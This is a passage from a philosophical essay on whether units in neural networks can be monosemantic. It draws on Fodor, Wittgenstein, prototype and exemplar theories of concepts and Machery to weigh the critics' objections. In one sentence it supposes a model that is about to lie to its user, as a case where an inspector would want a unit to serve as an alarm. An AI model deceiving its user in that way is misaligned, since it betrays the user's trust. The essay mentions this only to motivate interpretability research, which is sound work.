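He concedes that "keep always means keep" is "utterly empty" as an explanation, but thinks Jackendoff's explanation is no better. He also accepts that "bank" has more than one meaning, so his denial of polysemy does not extend to homonymy.

Fodor has an answer to the example of the culture with separate concepts for two kinds of gate. English has "spoiled" and also "addled", which in his example means the same thing but applies only to eggs. A language with one word for both would not have a polysemous word; English would just have an extra word with a narrower use. By the same reasoning, "gate" is not polysemous just because another language uses two words where English uses one.

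Other atomists think Fodor's view is too strong. Quilty-Dunn (2021), in *Polysemy and thought*, keeps the unstructured symbols but argues that polysemy refutes Fodor's version of atomism. He proposes that concepts are pointers to stored information, which people can use to generate several related senses from a single symbol. On that account, atomism alone does not show that concepts are not polysemous.

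Even if Fodor is right about minds, it is hard to derive from his theory a test of whether a unit has a single meaning. Suppose that a unit has one meaning if it has a lawful connection to one property. Unit 4e:55 would then pass, because it is connected to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, and therefore to the single property of being any of the three. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fodor's solution, in earlier work, was to ask which connections depend on which. A cow on a dark night may make someone think HORSE, but only because horses cause that thought. If horses didn't cause it, cows wouldn't either, but horses would still cause it if cows didn't.

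We could try this on a network by cutting the connections through which cats activate 4e:55 and checking whether cars still activate it. If they did, that would be a reason to say the neuron has two contents. But InceptionV1's dog-head neurons combine signals from separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. Cutting the connections from one set of detectors would probably leave the response to heads facing the other way intact, so by this test a dog-head neuron would also have two contents.

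A defender could keep atomism and drop the lawful connections. Sam Scott (2001), in *The Psychological Implausibility of Naturalized Content*, argues that atomism became mixed up with the separate project of explaining content in naturalistic terms, and that the combination is self-defeating. But without the connections, atomism does not tell us what any unit is about. Fodor's account of having a concept does not help either. *Fodor on Concept Possession* quotes him as saying that having the concept TABLE is being able to think about tables as such, which is something a person does, not a single neuron. Atomism also implies little about neurons, because a symbol with no smaller symbols inside it could still be a pattern across thousands of cells.

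A more useful part of the theory is its claim that BROWN has to be present whenever someone thinks BROWN COW. Fodor notes that this would not be so if the thought used an unstructured symbol BROWNCOW. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, a latent for red triangles that is active without any latent for red is like BROWNCOW. Researchers can test whether a dictionary has found reusable parts by checking whether the same latent is active for red triangles and red squares, but they would still not know whether each part has a single meaning.

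In *On Monosemy*, the linguist Charles Ruhl argued that most words that seem polysemous have one general meaning and that context supplies the variation. A dictionary may list separate senses of "open" for "open a door", "open a letter" and "open an account", but readers can tell which one is intended only from the noun that follows, so on Ruhl's view the variation belongs to the context. Wallis Reid, another linguist, added that once we allow for context, a definition with several senses gives no more information than a definition with one. Falkum (2015) also emphasises what people infer from context, but uses it to explain how polysemy arises, whereas Ruhl mostly denies that words are polysemous.

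Ruhl's approach is too permissive when applied to units, because it would make every neuron monosemantic. Whenever a neuron fires, it sends its signal through the same outgoing connections, and the other active neurons provide the context. We could therefore say that 4e:55 always makes the same general contribution and that other neurons indicate whether a cat or a car is present. Calling a neuron monosemantic in this sense is as uninformative as saying that "keep always means keep".

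To avoid this, someone has to state the general meaning clearly enough for others to predict new cases from it, as they could predict ferrets from "sleekness". Jackendoff told Fodor in a letter that the uses of "keep" share something abstract that cannot be expressed in language. Fodor replied that the definition might then as well be a row of punctuation marks. A single meaning that nobody can state is of equally little use to someone inspecting a network.

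### What an inspector needs from a label

Smith begins his essay by quoting Elhage and colleagues, who say it would be "very convenient" if neurons corresponded to clean features of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. According to the purpose reply, "convenient" should be read literally. Analysts need a label that predicts a unit's behaviour in every context, and the single-meaning standard describes that need without making any claim about minds. Similarly, electricians label the wires in a building to tell them apart, and the fact that nerves have no labels is no objection to doing so.

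Barez and colleagues describe a neuron that would meet the requirement. Its activation is high whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing that activation moves the model's output towards or away from concepts related to blue. An analyst who knows the label "blue" can predict when the neuron will fire and how intervening on it will affect the output.

A label that lists unrelated things makes circuits hard to explain and can leave the analyst with ambiguous evidence. When 4e:55 fires, the analyst does not know whether the picture contains a cat or a car. That is a disadvantage for someone who wants to know what the network has detected, and it would be one even if every neuron in the human brain worked the same way.

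The purpose reply can be stricter than the unrelatedness reply. A unit might be active both when a model writes about a character who is lying and when the model is about to lie to its user. These contents are closely related, and many people would call them one thing, but an inspector who wanted to use the unit as an alarm would need to tell them apart. Someone searching for articles about the press, however, might not need separate units for newspaper companies and newsprint. How finely to divide a unit's inputs therefore depends on what the unit is used for.

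Critics can also point out that the labels given to units are human concepts, and as loose as other human concepts. Suppose the best label for a unit is "games". If the unit is active for military exercises, stock-market simulations or a child throwing a ball against a wall, two analysts might disagree about whether the label has failed. They could add conditions to the label, but it would soon be too long to be much use in explaining a circuit.

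Human concepts can leave out information that a network needs for its task. Concept bottleneck models, which must pass their computation through a layer of concepts that people choose in advance, are an example. Barez and colleagues report that these models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts are not expressive enough. A newer type recovers the accuracy by letting the layer carry extra information, but some of that information is uninterpretable.

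Even an accurate label may explain little about what a unit does. Smith points out that a unit for Arabic might only recognise Arabic letters, or it might also respond to grammar. "Arabic" would be a good label in both cases, although the network would be doing something much more complicated in the second.

Researchers could still measure how loose a label is by asking several people to predict a unit's activity from it and seeing how much they disagree. "Arabic script" would presumably cause much less disagreement than "games". The looseness of human concepts therefore does not rescue the fairness argument, because labels can be useful without being exact. Looseness is a more serious problem for someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour, since the label may be unclear in the cases that matter most.

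### More and less monosemantic

The degree reply requires no threshold at which a unit counts as monosemantic. People can agree that one room is tidier than another without agreeing on when a room counts as tidy. Smith concedes that some units are more monosemantic than others, which fits this reply, and he suggests that monosemanticity may be acceptable as a "directional definition".

OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons shows how such a comparison can work. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the model's 307,200 neurons. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, those explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, but a neuron whose explanation captures 70% of the variance ranks above one at 20% wherever we put the threshold. The low total is weaker evidence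 that the neurons were polysemantic, because GPT-4 may have missed patterns that a better explainer would find.

Comparisons between latents would also be of little interest if every training run produced entirely different ones. Alexander describes how Bricken and colleagues checked this by comparing two separately trained sets of 4,096 latents. The median correlation between latents in one set and their closest counterparts in the other was 0.72. This suggests that many latents reflect something more stable than the accidents of one training run, although a latent that reappears could still have several meanings.

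A comparative standard gives researchers no reason to stop making units more monosemantic. Smith cites an observation by Leo Gao that a sufficiently wide SAE could learn a separate latent for each item in its data. Each latent would respond to exactly one thing, but the dictionary would be useless as an explanation. Making units more monosemantic therefore can't always be an improvement. Researchers need some further condition, such as a limit on the size of the dictionary or a requirement that its parts recur in different combinations.

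If a network had one true set of features, a wide enough dictionary should converge on it. In the comments on his essay, Smith said that, as far as he knew, nobody had found evidence of this even in toy models. He later wrote that SAEs are more useful as approximate tools for exploration than as a way to find a model's true variables. A dictionary that is better than the last one is useful for exploration even if nobody knows what a perfect one would look like, but a safety plan that depends on a complete catalogue of single-meaning units needs more than a relative improvement.

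### What the replies leave open

None of the four replies answers all three arguments:

| Reply | Coherence argument | Fairness argument | Prediction argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelatedness | In part. Clear cases like cats and cars survive, but closely related contents remain undecided. | Largely. Most polysemous words would pass, though homonyms would not. | No. Networks could still mix unrelated contents. |
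| Level | No. Atomism and monosemy do not supply a way to count a unit's meanings. | Only if human concepts do have single contents. | In part. Polysemous words are poor evidence about the parts of a mind, but recordings of neurons could be better evidence. |
| Purpose | In part. The job determines how finely to divide a unit's inputs, but people choose the job. | Yes, if single-meaning labels really help inspectors. | No. A useful standard may be impossible to meet. |
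| Degree | In part. Comparisons survive, but nothing marks the point of exactly one meaning. | Yes. There is no pass mark for minds to fail. | No. It only makes falling short less damaging. |

The prediction argument holds up best because it is a forecast, which has to be settled by evidence about minds and networks. Four factual questions remain. The first is what human concepts contain, and whether a concept like GAME can be a single concept without a definition. The level reply depends on the answer. The second is whether people store the related senses of a word as one general meaning or as several separate ones. The answer would show whether Ruhl's account describes what speakers know, and whether their minds treat polysemy differently from homonymy, as we would expect if the unrelatedness reply is right.

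The third question is how selectively individual human neurons respond, because the fairness and prediction arguments both assume things about the parts of minds that we can't establish from facts about words. The last question is what units in artificial networks respond to, including how often one unit covers several senses of the same word and whether those senses are related.

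## Whether a concept without a definition is one concept: prototypes and exemplars

Nobody has produced a definition of "game" that most people accept, yet few speakers feel that the word is ambiguous. If GAME is a single concept, something other than a definition must make it one. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several candidates, and each can also serve as a design for a network unit. Suppose a unit became active for exactly the things a given theory says a person would apply the concept to, and as strongly as the theory predicts. Would someone inspecting that unit conclude that it had one meaning?

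### Definitions and the case of games

According to the definitional, or classical, theory, a concept consists of conditions that a thing must meet to fall under it. TRIANGLE would consist of "closed flat figure" and "three straight sides", and anything that meets both conditions is a triangle. Margolis and Laurence explain that the theory is attractive because the same conditions determine what the concept refers to, guide how people sort things, and account for learning, since people can assemble a new concept from concepts they already have. They also note that few people hold the theory today.

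A unit built this way would be active when every condition held and inactive otherwise. It would be an ideal monosemantic unit, because one description would cover all its inputs and there would be no weak or doubtful cases. But neuron 4e:55 could also count as monosemantic if someone defined its content as "cat face, cat leg or car front".

Wittgenstein dealt with that manoeuvre in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), sections 65 to 71. An imagined critic complains that he has never said what all language has in common. He replies that nothing is common to all of it, and asks the reader to look at games without assuming that they must share something. Chess has a winner and a loser, but patience has no opponent, and a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks most other features of games. Wittgenstein finds only overlapping,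 crisscrossing similarities, which he calls family resemblances because build, eye colour and gait overlap in the same way among relatives. He compares the concept to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres although none runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein says it is "only playing with words" to claim that what all games have in common is the whole list of their shared properties joined by "or". One might as well say that something runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres. The same objection rules out counting "cat face, cat leg or car front" as a single meaning. Shawver, in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, suggests looking for a property common to everything we call "food", including spoiled food, dog food, wax apples and the pretend food at a child's tea party. She says "something to do with eating" describes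 how we talk about wax apples but is not a property of the apples.

Wittgenstein denies that the lack of a definition is a gap in anyone's knowledge. People can draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose, but they could use the word before they drew it, just as they could measure in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein replies that "Stand roughly there" is a usable instruction. Shawver's *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* gives the everyday example of a person who has to leave "around one" and asks a friend to call before then.

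These remarks count against the idea that a concept without a definition must be several concepts. Wittgenstein calls "game" a concept with blurred edges and does not divide it into senses, which makes it more like a vague word than like "paper" or "bank". But overlapping similarity can't be enough to make something one concept, because it is too easy to find. A cat resembles a toy cat, a toy cat resembles a toy car, and a toy car resembles a car, so a chain of resemblances also joins cats and cars, the two subjects of 4e:55.

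One way to tell the cases apart is to check whether the unit responds to the middle of the chain. A unit for games should respond to patience and solitary ball-throwing as well as to chess and football, because the in-between cases connect the ends. The images that activate 4e:55 come from the two ends, and nobody has reported that it responds to a series of things in between. A unit that responds to two groups of inputs but to nothing that links them lacks the structure Wittgenstein described, even if someone can think of a link.

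Some philosophers doubt that Wittgenstein meant resemblance to hold the concept together. *Family resemblances and criteria* argues, against the usual reading, that members of the Churchill family look alike because they are related, and that a stranger does not join the family by looking like them. On that reading, games might belong together because of connections such as a shared history, and their similarities might result from those connections. McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, accepts that only various similarities unite games but thinks that the family comparison is misconceived and that philosophers should drop it. If connections matter more than resemblance, an inspector deciding whether a unit has one meaning would need to look at its inputs and also find out why the network groups them together.

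### How typical members resemble the rest

Wittgenstein told his readers to look, but he did not count anything, as Rosch and Mervis (1975) later did in *Family Resemblances*. They took six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each, ranging from the most typical to the least. Earlier volunteers had rated typicality by how well each item fitted their idea of the category. Chair ranked first for furniture and telephone last. The weapons ranged from gun through tear gas and fists to words, foot and screwdriver.

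Four hundred psychology students then listed the attributes of these things. Each student saw six items, one from each category, and had a minute and a half to write down what was characteristic of each. Twenty students described each item. Two judges removed attributes that were plainly false of an item and added any that were plainly true of it but that nobody had listed for it.

In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. Even a universal attribute could be of little help in identifying the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of bread and beef. Most shared attributes belonged to only some members, as family resemblance would predict.

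To measure how strongly an item resembles the rest of its category, Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of members that have it, and added up the weights of the item's attributes:

$$R(i) = \sum_{a \,\in\, i} n_a$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of members with attribute $a$, and the sum runs over the attributes of item $i$. Take a category with five members, each with three attributes: ABC, BCD, CDA, DAB and ABE. Attributes A and B each occur in four members, C and D in three, and E in one. ABC therefore scores 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. DAB also scores 11, BCD and CDA score 10, and ABE scores 9. No attribute belongs to all five members, so the category has no definition of the form "everything with A". It still has better and worse members, and ABE is the worst because no other member has E.

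In the real categories, the rank correlation between this score and typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Rosch and Mervis worried that the score treats the step from one member to two as equal to the step from 18 to 19, so they repeated the analysis with the logarithms of the weights and got almost the same results. Frequency does not explain typicality nearly as well. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out that people may see rugs as often as tables, although a table is a much more typical piece of furniture.

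Rosch and Mervis also counted the attributes shared by the five most typical members of each category, and those shared by the five least typical:

| Category | Shared by the five most typical | Shared by the five least typical |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 21 | 0 |

They used these counts to explain why people who heard about the work kept insisting that all members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when every attribute they suggested had a counterexample. People who hear "clothing" probably think of trousers and shirts, which share many attributes, and forget about purses and necklaces.

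Someone who reads only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly could make the same mistake. If a unit responded to clothing in proportion to typicality, its top examples would share 21 attributes and seem to fit a definition, even though its weak but genuine examples would share none. Sampling from the whole range of activations, as Bricken and colleagues did, avoids that mistake but could lead an annotator to underrate the consistency of a unit like this. The annotator would find necklaces and wristwatches among the weaker examples and might conclude that the unit had a second meaning.

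Suppose a unit's activation measures similarity to a prototype, a summary of the attributes typical of a category. For furniture, activation would have a single peak at things like chairs and would weaken as things became less similar to the prototype, until it was about as weak for telephones as for some things that are not furniture. Such a unit has no definition, but it is reasonable to call it monosemantic because every response depends on similarity to the same prototype. Evidence of a second meaning would be a second peak, a group of inputs that activate the unit strongly although they are far from the prototype. Weak responses to assorted things would not be evidence of a second meaning.

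Another of Rosch and Mervis's results fits the idea of a single peak. Fifteen people rated how similar the members of a category were to one another and to the category's name, and a computer placed the members and the name in a space where similar things lay close together. In all five categories tested this way, the name and the most typical members lay near the centre. Rosch and Mervis generally found the dimensions of these spaces hard to interpret, but they could still tell what was central.

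The categories in that study were broad, and narrower ones fit the definitional theory better. When Rosch and Mervis showed people 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, people listed many more attributes shared by every member of a category. Family resemblance still predicted which pictures people found typical, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Shared attributes are therefore scarcer for concepts like FURNITURE than for concepts like CHAIR. Many labels in interpretability research, such as "dog" or "car", are about as specific as CHAIR, and the critics' appeal to Wittgenstein is weaker for them.

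Correlations cannot show that resemblance makes things typical, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories. They taught 30 students to sort strings of five letters and digits into two groups of six, with no symbol common to all six members of a group. In one design, students averaged 2.8 errors on the strings that shared the most symbols with the rest of their group and 5.5 on those that shared the fewest. Even after practice, they identified the second kind more slowly, in 692 milliseconds compared with 560 for the first. There was no such difference in a control design where all six strings overlapped equally with the rest of their group.

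The control strings were no longer equal when the researchers changed the group that students had to tell them apart from. If that group used some of the same symbols, strings with many of the shared symbols became harder to learn and students ranked them as less typical, even though the members of the category had not changed. How good an example something is therefore depends partly on the alternatives. A unit that separates dogs from wolves might have different best examples from one that separates dogs from cars, although "dog" would be a fair label for both.

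Rosch and Mervis described the structure of categories, not what people store in memory or how they use it. They admitted that separate attributes like "has legs" might be an "analytic myth", since the context of an attribute can change how people understand it. Their correlations also used averages over many people, so individuals' concepts could have somewhat different structures even if the averages show a family resemblance.

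### Odd numbers and pet fish

Many psychologists took graded typicality as a sign that a category has no definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested that inference on categories that do have definitions. They asked people to rate how good an example each member was of ordinary categories, such as fruit and sport, and of four defined ones, namely odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. People rated some members as better examples than others in every category, including odd numbers. In both kinds of category, they were also quicker to confirm that a typical member belonged than a less typical one. In a third experiment, the researchers first asked a new group whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. These people said that being an odd number was not, but they still rated some odd numbers as better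 examples than others.

This means that a concept can have a definition even if some of its members are better examples than others. It is a weaker objection to Rosch and Mervis than it may seem, because they had said that their principle applied whether or not a category had formal criteria. Their evidence that furniture and weapons lack common attributes came from attribute lists and did not depend on the typicality ratings.

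Separate evidence concerns membership itself. The study *Natural categories*, by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, asked Princeton undergraduates whether items belonged to categories, and concluded that the categories have no clear boundaries. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, when people answered the same questions again, they changed their minds on 22% of the intermediate cases, such as whether an olive is a fruit or curtains are furniture. They did so less than 3% of the time for the best examples and the clear non-members, so carelessness does not explain the difference. People doubt whether an olive is a fruit, whereas they can find 3 a better example of an odd number than 447 without doubting that 447 is odd.

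Armstrong and colleagues sketch a dual theory to explain their results. In this theory, a concept has a core, which determines what belongs to it, and an identification procedure, which people use to recognize members quickly. For GRANDMOTHER, the core is "mother of a parent", and people using the procedure look for things like grey hair. Typicality would then come from the procedure and would not be evidence about the core. But Armstrong and colleagues also argue that lists of features are too poor to describe mental categories in general, so they do not offer the dual theory as a complete account.

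Other evidence suggests that the definition may control people's judgements less than the dual theory implies. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, and that people often reject triangles with three unequal sides. They make these mistakes even without a time limit and even when they can state the full definition. A sizeable minority believe that 400 is more even than 798. People asked to draw a "triangle" also draw more typical ones than people asked to draw a "three-sided polygon", although both terms describe the same figures.

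The number 798 is still even, and most people who classify it wrongly would presumably accept correction. But if ODD NUMBER were only a rule in the head, it is hard to see why the 7 and the 9 should matter. Someone inspecting a network can't tell from the shape of a unit's activation whether a rule lies behind it. A unit that responded more strongly to 3 than to 447 might belong to a system that divides by two and checks the remainder, or to one that compares each number with a few familiar odd ones. To tell which, a researcher would have to look at cases like 798, where the rule and the resemblance give different answers.

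The pet fish problem concerns how people combine concepts. A goldfish is a middling example of a pet (dogs and cats are better) and of a fish (trout and salmon are better), but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose its typicality is 0.5 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard rule for "and" in fuzzy logic, which deals in degrees of membership, takes the lower score and gives 0.4. Multiplying the scores gives 0.2, and averaging them gives 0.45. All three results are far too low. No formula that uses only those two scores can solve the problem, because an eel in a tank could have the same scores and be a poor example of a pet fish.

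Fodor used the problem to argue that concepts can't be prototypes. People understand PET FISH by combining PET with FISH, so concepts must combine, and prototypes apparently do not. Defenders of prototypes answer that people combine the attributes rather than the scores. Pets live in houses and fish live in water, so a pet fish lives in water in a house, which suggests a tank and therefore a small fish. People drop the attribute "furry" because fish aren't furry.

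That answer works, but it relies on knowing about tanks, which is part of neither prototype. Other combinations need even more outside knowledge. *Concepts and Categorization* gives the example of a "trout flashlight", which most people would take to be a flashlight for catching trout, not one with a picture of a trout on it. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, mention the butter knife, a short, blunt knife made for butter or cheese. They count the ability to understand new combinations, such as "apartment dog", among the basic things any theory of word meaning has to explain. A defender of prototypes can say that a concept includes a prototype, but has to add that the concept also gives access to much other knowledge.

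The dual theory offers a different solution. If cores combine and identification procedures do not, a pet fish is anything that meets the core conditions for both PET and FISH, and people learn separately what typical pet fish look like. This determines which things are pet fish, provided that PET and FISH have cores. The theory is harder to apply to a combination like "party game", because nobody has managed to state the core of GAME.

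The problem also limits what an inspector could learn from graded units. If a network had one unit that measured how typical a pet something is and another that measured how typical a fish it is, both could be monosemantic. Someone watching them could tell that an animal was somewhat typical of both, but not whether it was a goldfish or the eel. Smith's coloured shapes do not raise this problem, because a red triangle is just red and triangular. Where human concepts combine as PET and FISH do, a dictionary of single-meaning parts would leave out something the network might need, so a separate unit for pet fish would not be redundant in the way a unit for red triangles is.

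### Remembered examples

Exemplar theories do without the summary. *Theories of Concept Representation*, another textbook chapter, traces the idea to Medin and Schaffer (1978), who denied that people need a general description of a category. A person remembers individual members, or exemplars, and sorts a new thing by comparing it with them. To decide whether an animal is a bird, you compare it with both the birds and the other animals you remember.

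Medin and Schaffer's model multiplies similarities across attributes, so that a large mismatch on one attribute makes two things dissimilar even if they match on the others. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, which he published in the 1980s, extends this to things that differ by degrees. It places each thing at a point in a space and makes similarity fall off exponentially with distance:

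$$s(y,x) = e^{-c\,d(y,x)}$$

Here $d(y,x)$ is the distance between a new item $y$ and a remembered exemplar $x$, and $c$ determines how quickly similarity fades. The full model also lets people give some dimensions more attention than others. To find the probability that someone puts $y$ in category A, we add up its similarities to all the exemplars of A and divide by the total for both categories:

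$$P(A \mid y) = \frac{\sum_{x \in A} s(y,x)}{\sum_{x \in A} s(y,x) + \sum_{x \in B} s(y,x)}$$

Lake, in *Concepts as theories, and the knowledge view*, shows that prototype theory can use the same rule for choosing, changed only by replacing the sum over exemplars with the new item's similarity to the prototype. The two theories can therefore agree about many cases, but there are categories that only one of them can handle.

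Suppose category A contains small white blocks and large black blocks, and category B contains small black blocks and large white ones. If we write 0 for small or white and 1 for large or black, A has exemplars at (0,0) and (1,1), and B has exemplars at (0,1) and (1,0). Both categories have the same prototype, the average (½,½), which is a medium-sized grey block. A model that compares new items only with these averages can therefore do no better than guess.

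Now give the exemplar model a small white block, (0,0). Let $c$ be 2 and measure distance in city-block fashion, by adding the difference in size to the difference in colour. The block is at distance 0 from the first exemplar of A, which gives a similarity of 1, and at distance 2 from the other, which gives $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018. It is at distance 1 from each exemplar of B, and each of those similarities is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. The probability of choosing A is therefore

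$$\frac{1 + 0.018}{1 + 0.018 + 0.135 + 0.135} \approx 0.79$$

By symmetry, the model gives a large black block the same probability. It assigns a new block that is nearly white and fairly small, at (0.1, 0.1), to A with probability 0.72. So the model can treat two separate clusters as one category, even though a block midway between them is no more likely to be in A than in B.

The model's success depends almost entirely on having a stored exemplar in each cluster. If it had stored only the large black block as a member of A, it would assign the small white block to A with a probability of about 0.06, because both exemplars of B are closer. A person who noticed that the members of A are "small and white or large and black" could work out the missing case, but the model has no such rule, only two stored exemplars with the same label.

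A unit whose activation was the summed similarity to the exemplars of A would respond strongly to small white blocks and large black blocks, but only weakly to anything in between. Anyone looking at its strongest inputs would probably call it polysemantic. Yet on the exemplar theory it represents one concept, in the only sense of "one concept" that the theory provides. If human concepts are like this, critics are right that at least some of them would fail the single-meaning test.

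But by the same reasoning, almost any collection of things would be a concept. If cat faces, cat legs and car fronts are on one list of exemplars, the formula yields a unit much like 4e:55. The sum does not depend on whether the exemplars are related to one another. In a laboratory, the exemplars of A belong together because the experimenter says "correct" when a participant groups them. Outside the laboratory, a shared word might group exemplars, but then riverbanks and financial institutions would be exemplars of a single concept BANK. Exemplar theory needs an account of what puts things on the same list. Until it has one, the two-cluster case is poor evidence that unrelated contents can form one human concept.

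Two clusters can still share one meaning. InceptionV1's dog-head neurons seem to have one meaning because front-facing heads connect the left-facing and right-facing ones. Anyone counting peaks would need to check for such a connection before treating each peak as a separate meaning.

The evidence that people use exemplars is strong for some tasks. Jones (2018) writes that accounts of categorization have converged on the superiority of exemplar models. But in much of the research behind these models, people learn made-up categories. *Categorization and Concepts* explains that researchers choose unfamiliar materials because they want a theory that works for any concept, whatever its content. According to Metapsychology's review of the psychologist Gregory Murphy's *The Big Book of Concepts*, Murphy thinks it is unclear what such experiments reveal about ordinary concepts, which have many more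 members, have a richer structure and are easier to learn.

*Exemplars and prototypes in natural language concepts* (2008) meets part of that complaint. It used versions of both models to predict people's ratings of how typical the members of 12 ordinary categories were. The exemplar model better predicted both average and individual ratings. Its exemplars were kinds, as apples and pears are kinds of fruit, rather than memories of individual objects. The finding therefore suggests that people represent a broad category by the narrower ones it contains. It leaves open how they represent the narrower ones, so APPLE could still be a prototype.

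In *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?*, Murphy (2016) raises the more basic objection that there is no exemplar theory of concepts in the broad sense. He accepts that remembered examples matter for some judgements and in many learning experiments, but he reviews several important findings about concepts for which nobody has proposed an exemplar explanation. The review in Metapsychology lists some of the topics he had in mind in his earlier book: why people name most things at the level of "dog" and not "animal" or "terrier", how they draw conclusions about a whole category, and how infants learn concepts.

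Lake and Murphy use the sentence "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals" for another purpose, but it also illustrates the difficulty here. A child who hears it learns something about all dolphins, perhaps without ever having seen one. The child could attach the fact to every dolphin stored in memory, but there may be none, and it is simpler to suppose that something in the child's mind stands for dolphins in general. If Murphy is right, the generalized context model describes how people sort things into groups, and the blocks show only that people could learn to sort two clusters under one label. Further evidence would be needed to show that ordinary concepts are like this.

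### One concept or several

Philosophers and psychologists who have followed this debate tend to suspect that each side is partly right. People do seem to know what a typical dog is like, remember particular dogs, and have beliefs about why dogs behave as they do. Some psychologists hold the "theory theory", which says that a concept consists of such causal and explanatory beliefs. Machery (2009) argues in his *Précis of Doing without Concepts* that prototypes, exemplars and theories are different kinds of thing, that people have all three for the same category, and that psychologists should therefore probably give up the notion of a concept.

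He first defines "concept" as psychologists use the word. A concept of dogs is a body of information about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most kinds of higher thinking about dogs. "By default" excludes things that people know but have to search for. For example, nobody who reads "A cheetah can outrun a man" thinks of a day-old cheetah or one with a hundred-pound weight on its back.

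Some psychologists deny that any such stable body of information exists. Lawrence Barsalou found that people's typicality ratings change with the point of view they adopt, and that two people's ratings correlate at only about 0.5. He suggested that people build a concept afresh each time they need one. In another study, people treated cows and goats as the typical farm animals in sentences about milking, and horses and mules in sentences about riding. If concepts were this fluid, a unit would be unlikely to match one human label, because the label would mean something different on each occasion.

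Machery thinks the evidence shows much less. Asking which animals are typical animals to milk and which are typical animals to ride is asking about two different categories. Disagreement between people does not show that one person's concept is unstable, and when Barsalou tested the same people twice, each person's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.8. Another of Barsalou's experiments points to a stable core of information. People took no longer to confirm that skunks smell after a sentence about a skunk under a willow than after one about a skunk stinking up the neighbourhood, so the smell seems to come to mind whatever the context. But they took longer to confirm that a roof can be walked on when the sentence gave no reason to think of it.

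A default body of information could still be several concepts, and Machery proposes two tests for this. Two pieces of information about water, such as that it is usually transparent and that it consists of H₂O, belong to different concepts if retrieving one does not make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgements that the person regards as equally authoritative. GRANDMOTHER counts as a single concept on the second test. Someone who expects grandmothers to have grey hair may doubt that a young-looking woman is one, but will drop the doubt on learning that her child has a child.

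Hybrid theorists accept nearly all of Machery's evidence but reject his conclusion. In their view, a prototype, a set of remembered examples and a theory can be parts of one concept even if they are different kinds of thing, just as an engine and wheels are parts of one car. The dual theory of Armstrong and colleagues is a simple two-part hybrid. Laurence and Margolis consider a version in which one unstructured symbol, of the sort atomists favour, is linked to several structures that do different jobs. The symbol would make DOG one concept, and the structures would explain how people recognize dogs, reason about them and rate some as more typical than others.

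A hybrid theory makes a substantive claim only if the parts of a concept work together, and Machery's tests are a fair way to find out whether they do. The answer may vary from one concept to another. Rosch and Mervis included "tomato" in two of their lists, and it ranked nineteenth in typicality among 20 fruits and twelfth among 20 vegetables. A person who knows some botany may say that a tomato is a fruit, but say while shopping that it is not. If she thinks her shopping answer is loose and the botanical one is correct, she has one concept of fruit that contains both a rule and a prototype. If she thinks each answer is correct in its own context, then by Machery's test she has two concepts of fruit, although she uses the same word for both and may never have noticed.

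This complicates the reply that words have several meanings but concepts have one. If Machery is right, even one sense of one word can lead to several bodies of information that sort the same things differently, so there is no single "concept of fruit" to compare a unit with. If hybrid theorists are right, the concept is a single item with several parts, and a unit could match the prototype without matching the rest.

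Suppose that a unit in a language model is active for apples and pears in recipes, and for tomatoes and cucumbers in botany textbooks. To decide whether "fruit" is one meaning or two here, a researcher could ask a question about the network like the one Machery asks about people. The test would use prompts in which the kitchen and botanical categories give different answers, and would check which category determines what the model does next. If the botanical rule consistently overrides resemblance, as parentage overrides grey hair in GRANDMOTHER, there is a case for one concept with several parts. If neither consistently overrides the other and the model's choice depends on the setting, the label "fruit" covers two categories that the network distinguishes.

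## Whether related word senses are one stored meaning or several

The "fruit" example concerned one sense of one word, but many common words have several related senses, which a speaker must keep in memory in some form. The survey *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024) cites an estimate that 40% of frequent English words are polysemous, and some scholars think that nearly every noun, verb and adjective is. By another estimate, only about 4% of English words have unrelated meanings.

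The unrelatedness reply is easier to defend if people store "paper" and "bank" differently. If they store the newspaper and material senses of "paper" separately, just as they store the two kinds of bank, the distinction between related and unrelated senses may matter for dictionaries and the history of English but not for how people remember words.

### Lists, cores and clusters

The simplest account is that people store a list of senses for each word. Linguists call a dictionary of this kind a sense enumeration lexicon. Katz and Fodor built one into their theory of language in 1963, though Fodor wrote in 1998 that there is no such thing as polysemy. In *Polysemy*, an earlier overview of the field, Falkum and Vicente explain that the account is appealing because once a listener has picked one sense for each word, they can work out what the sentence means as if no word were ambiguous.

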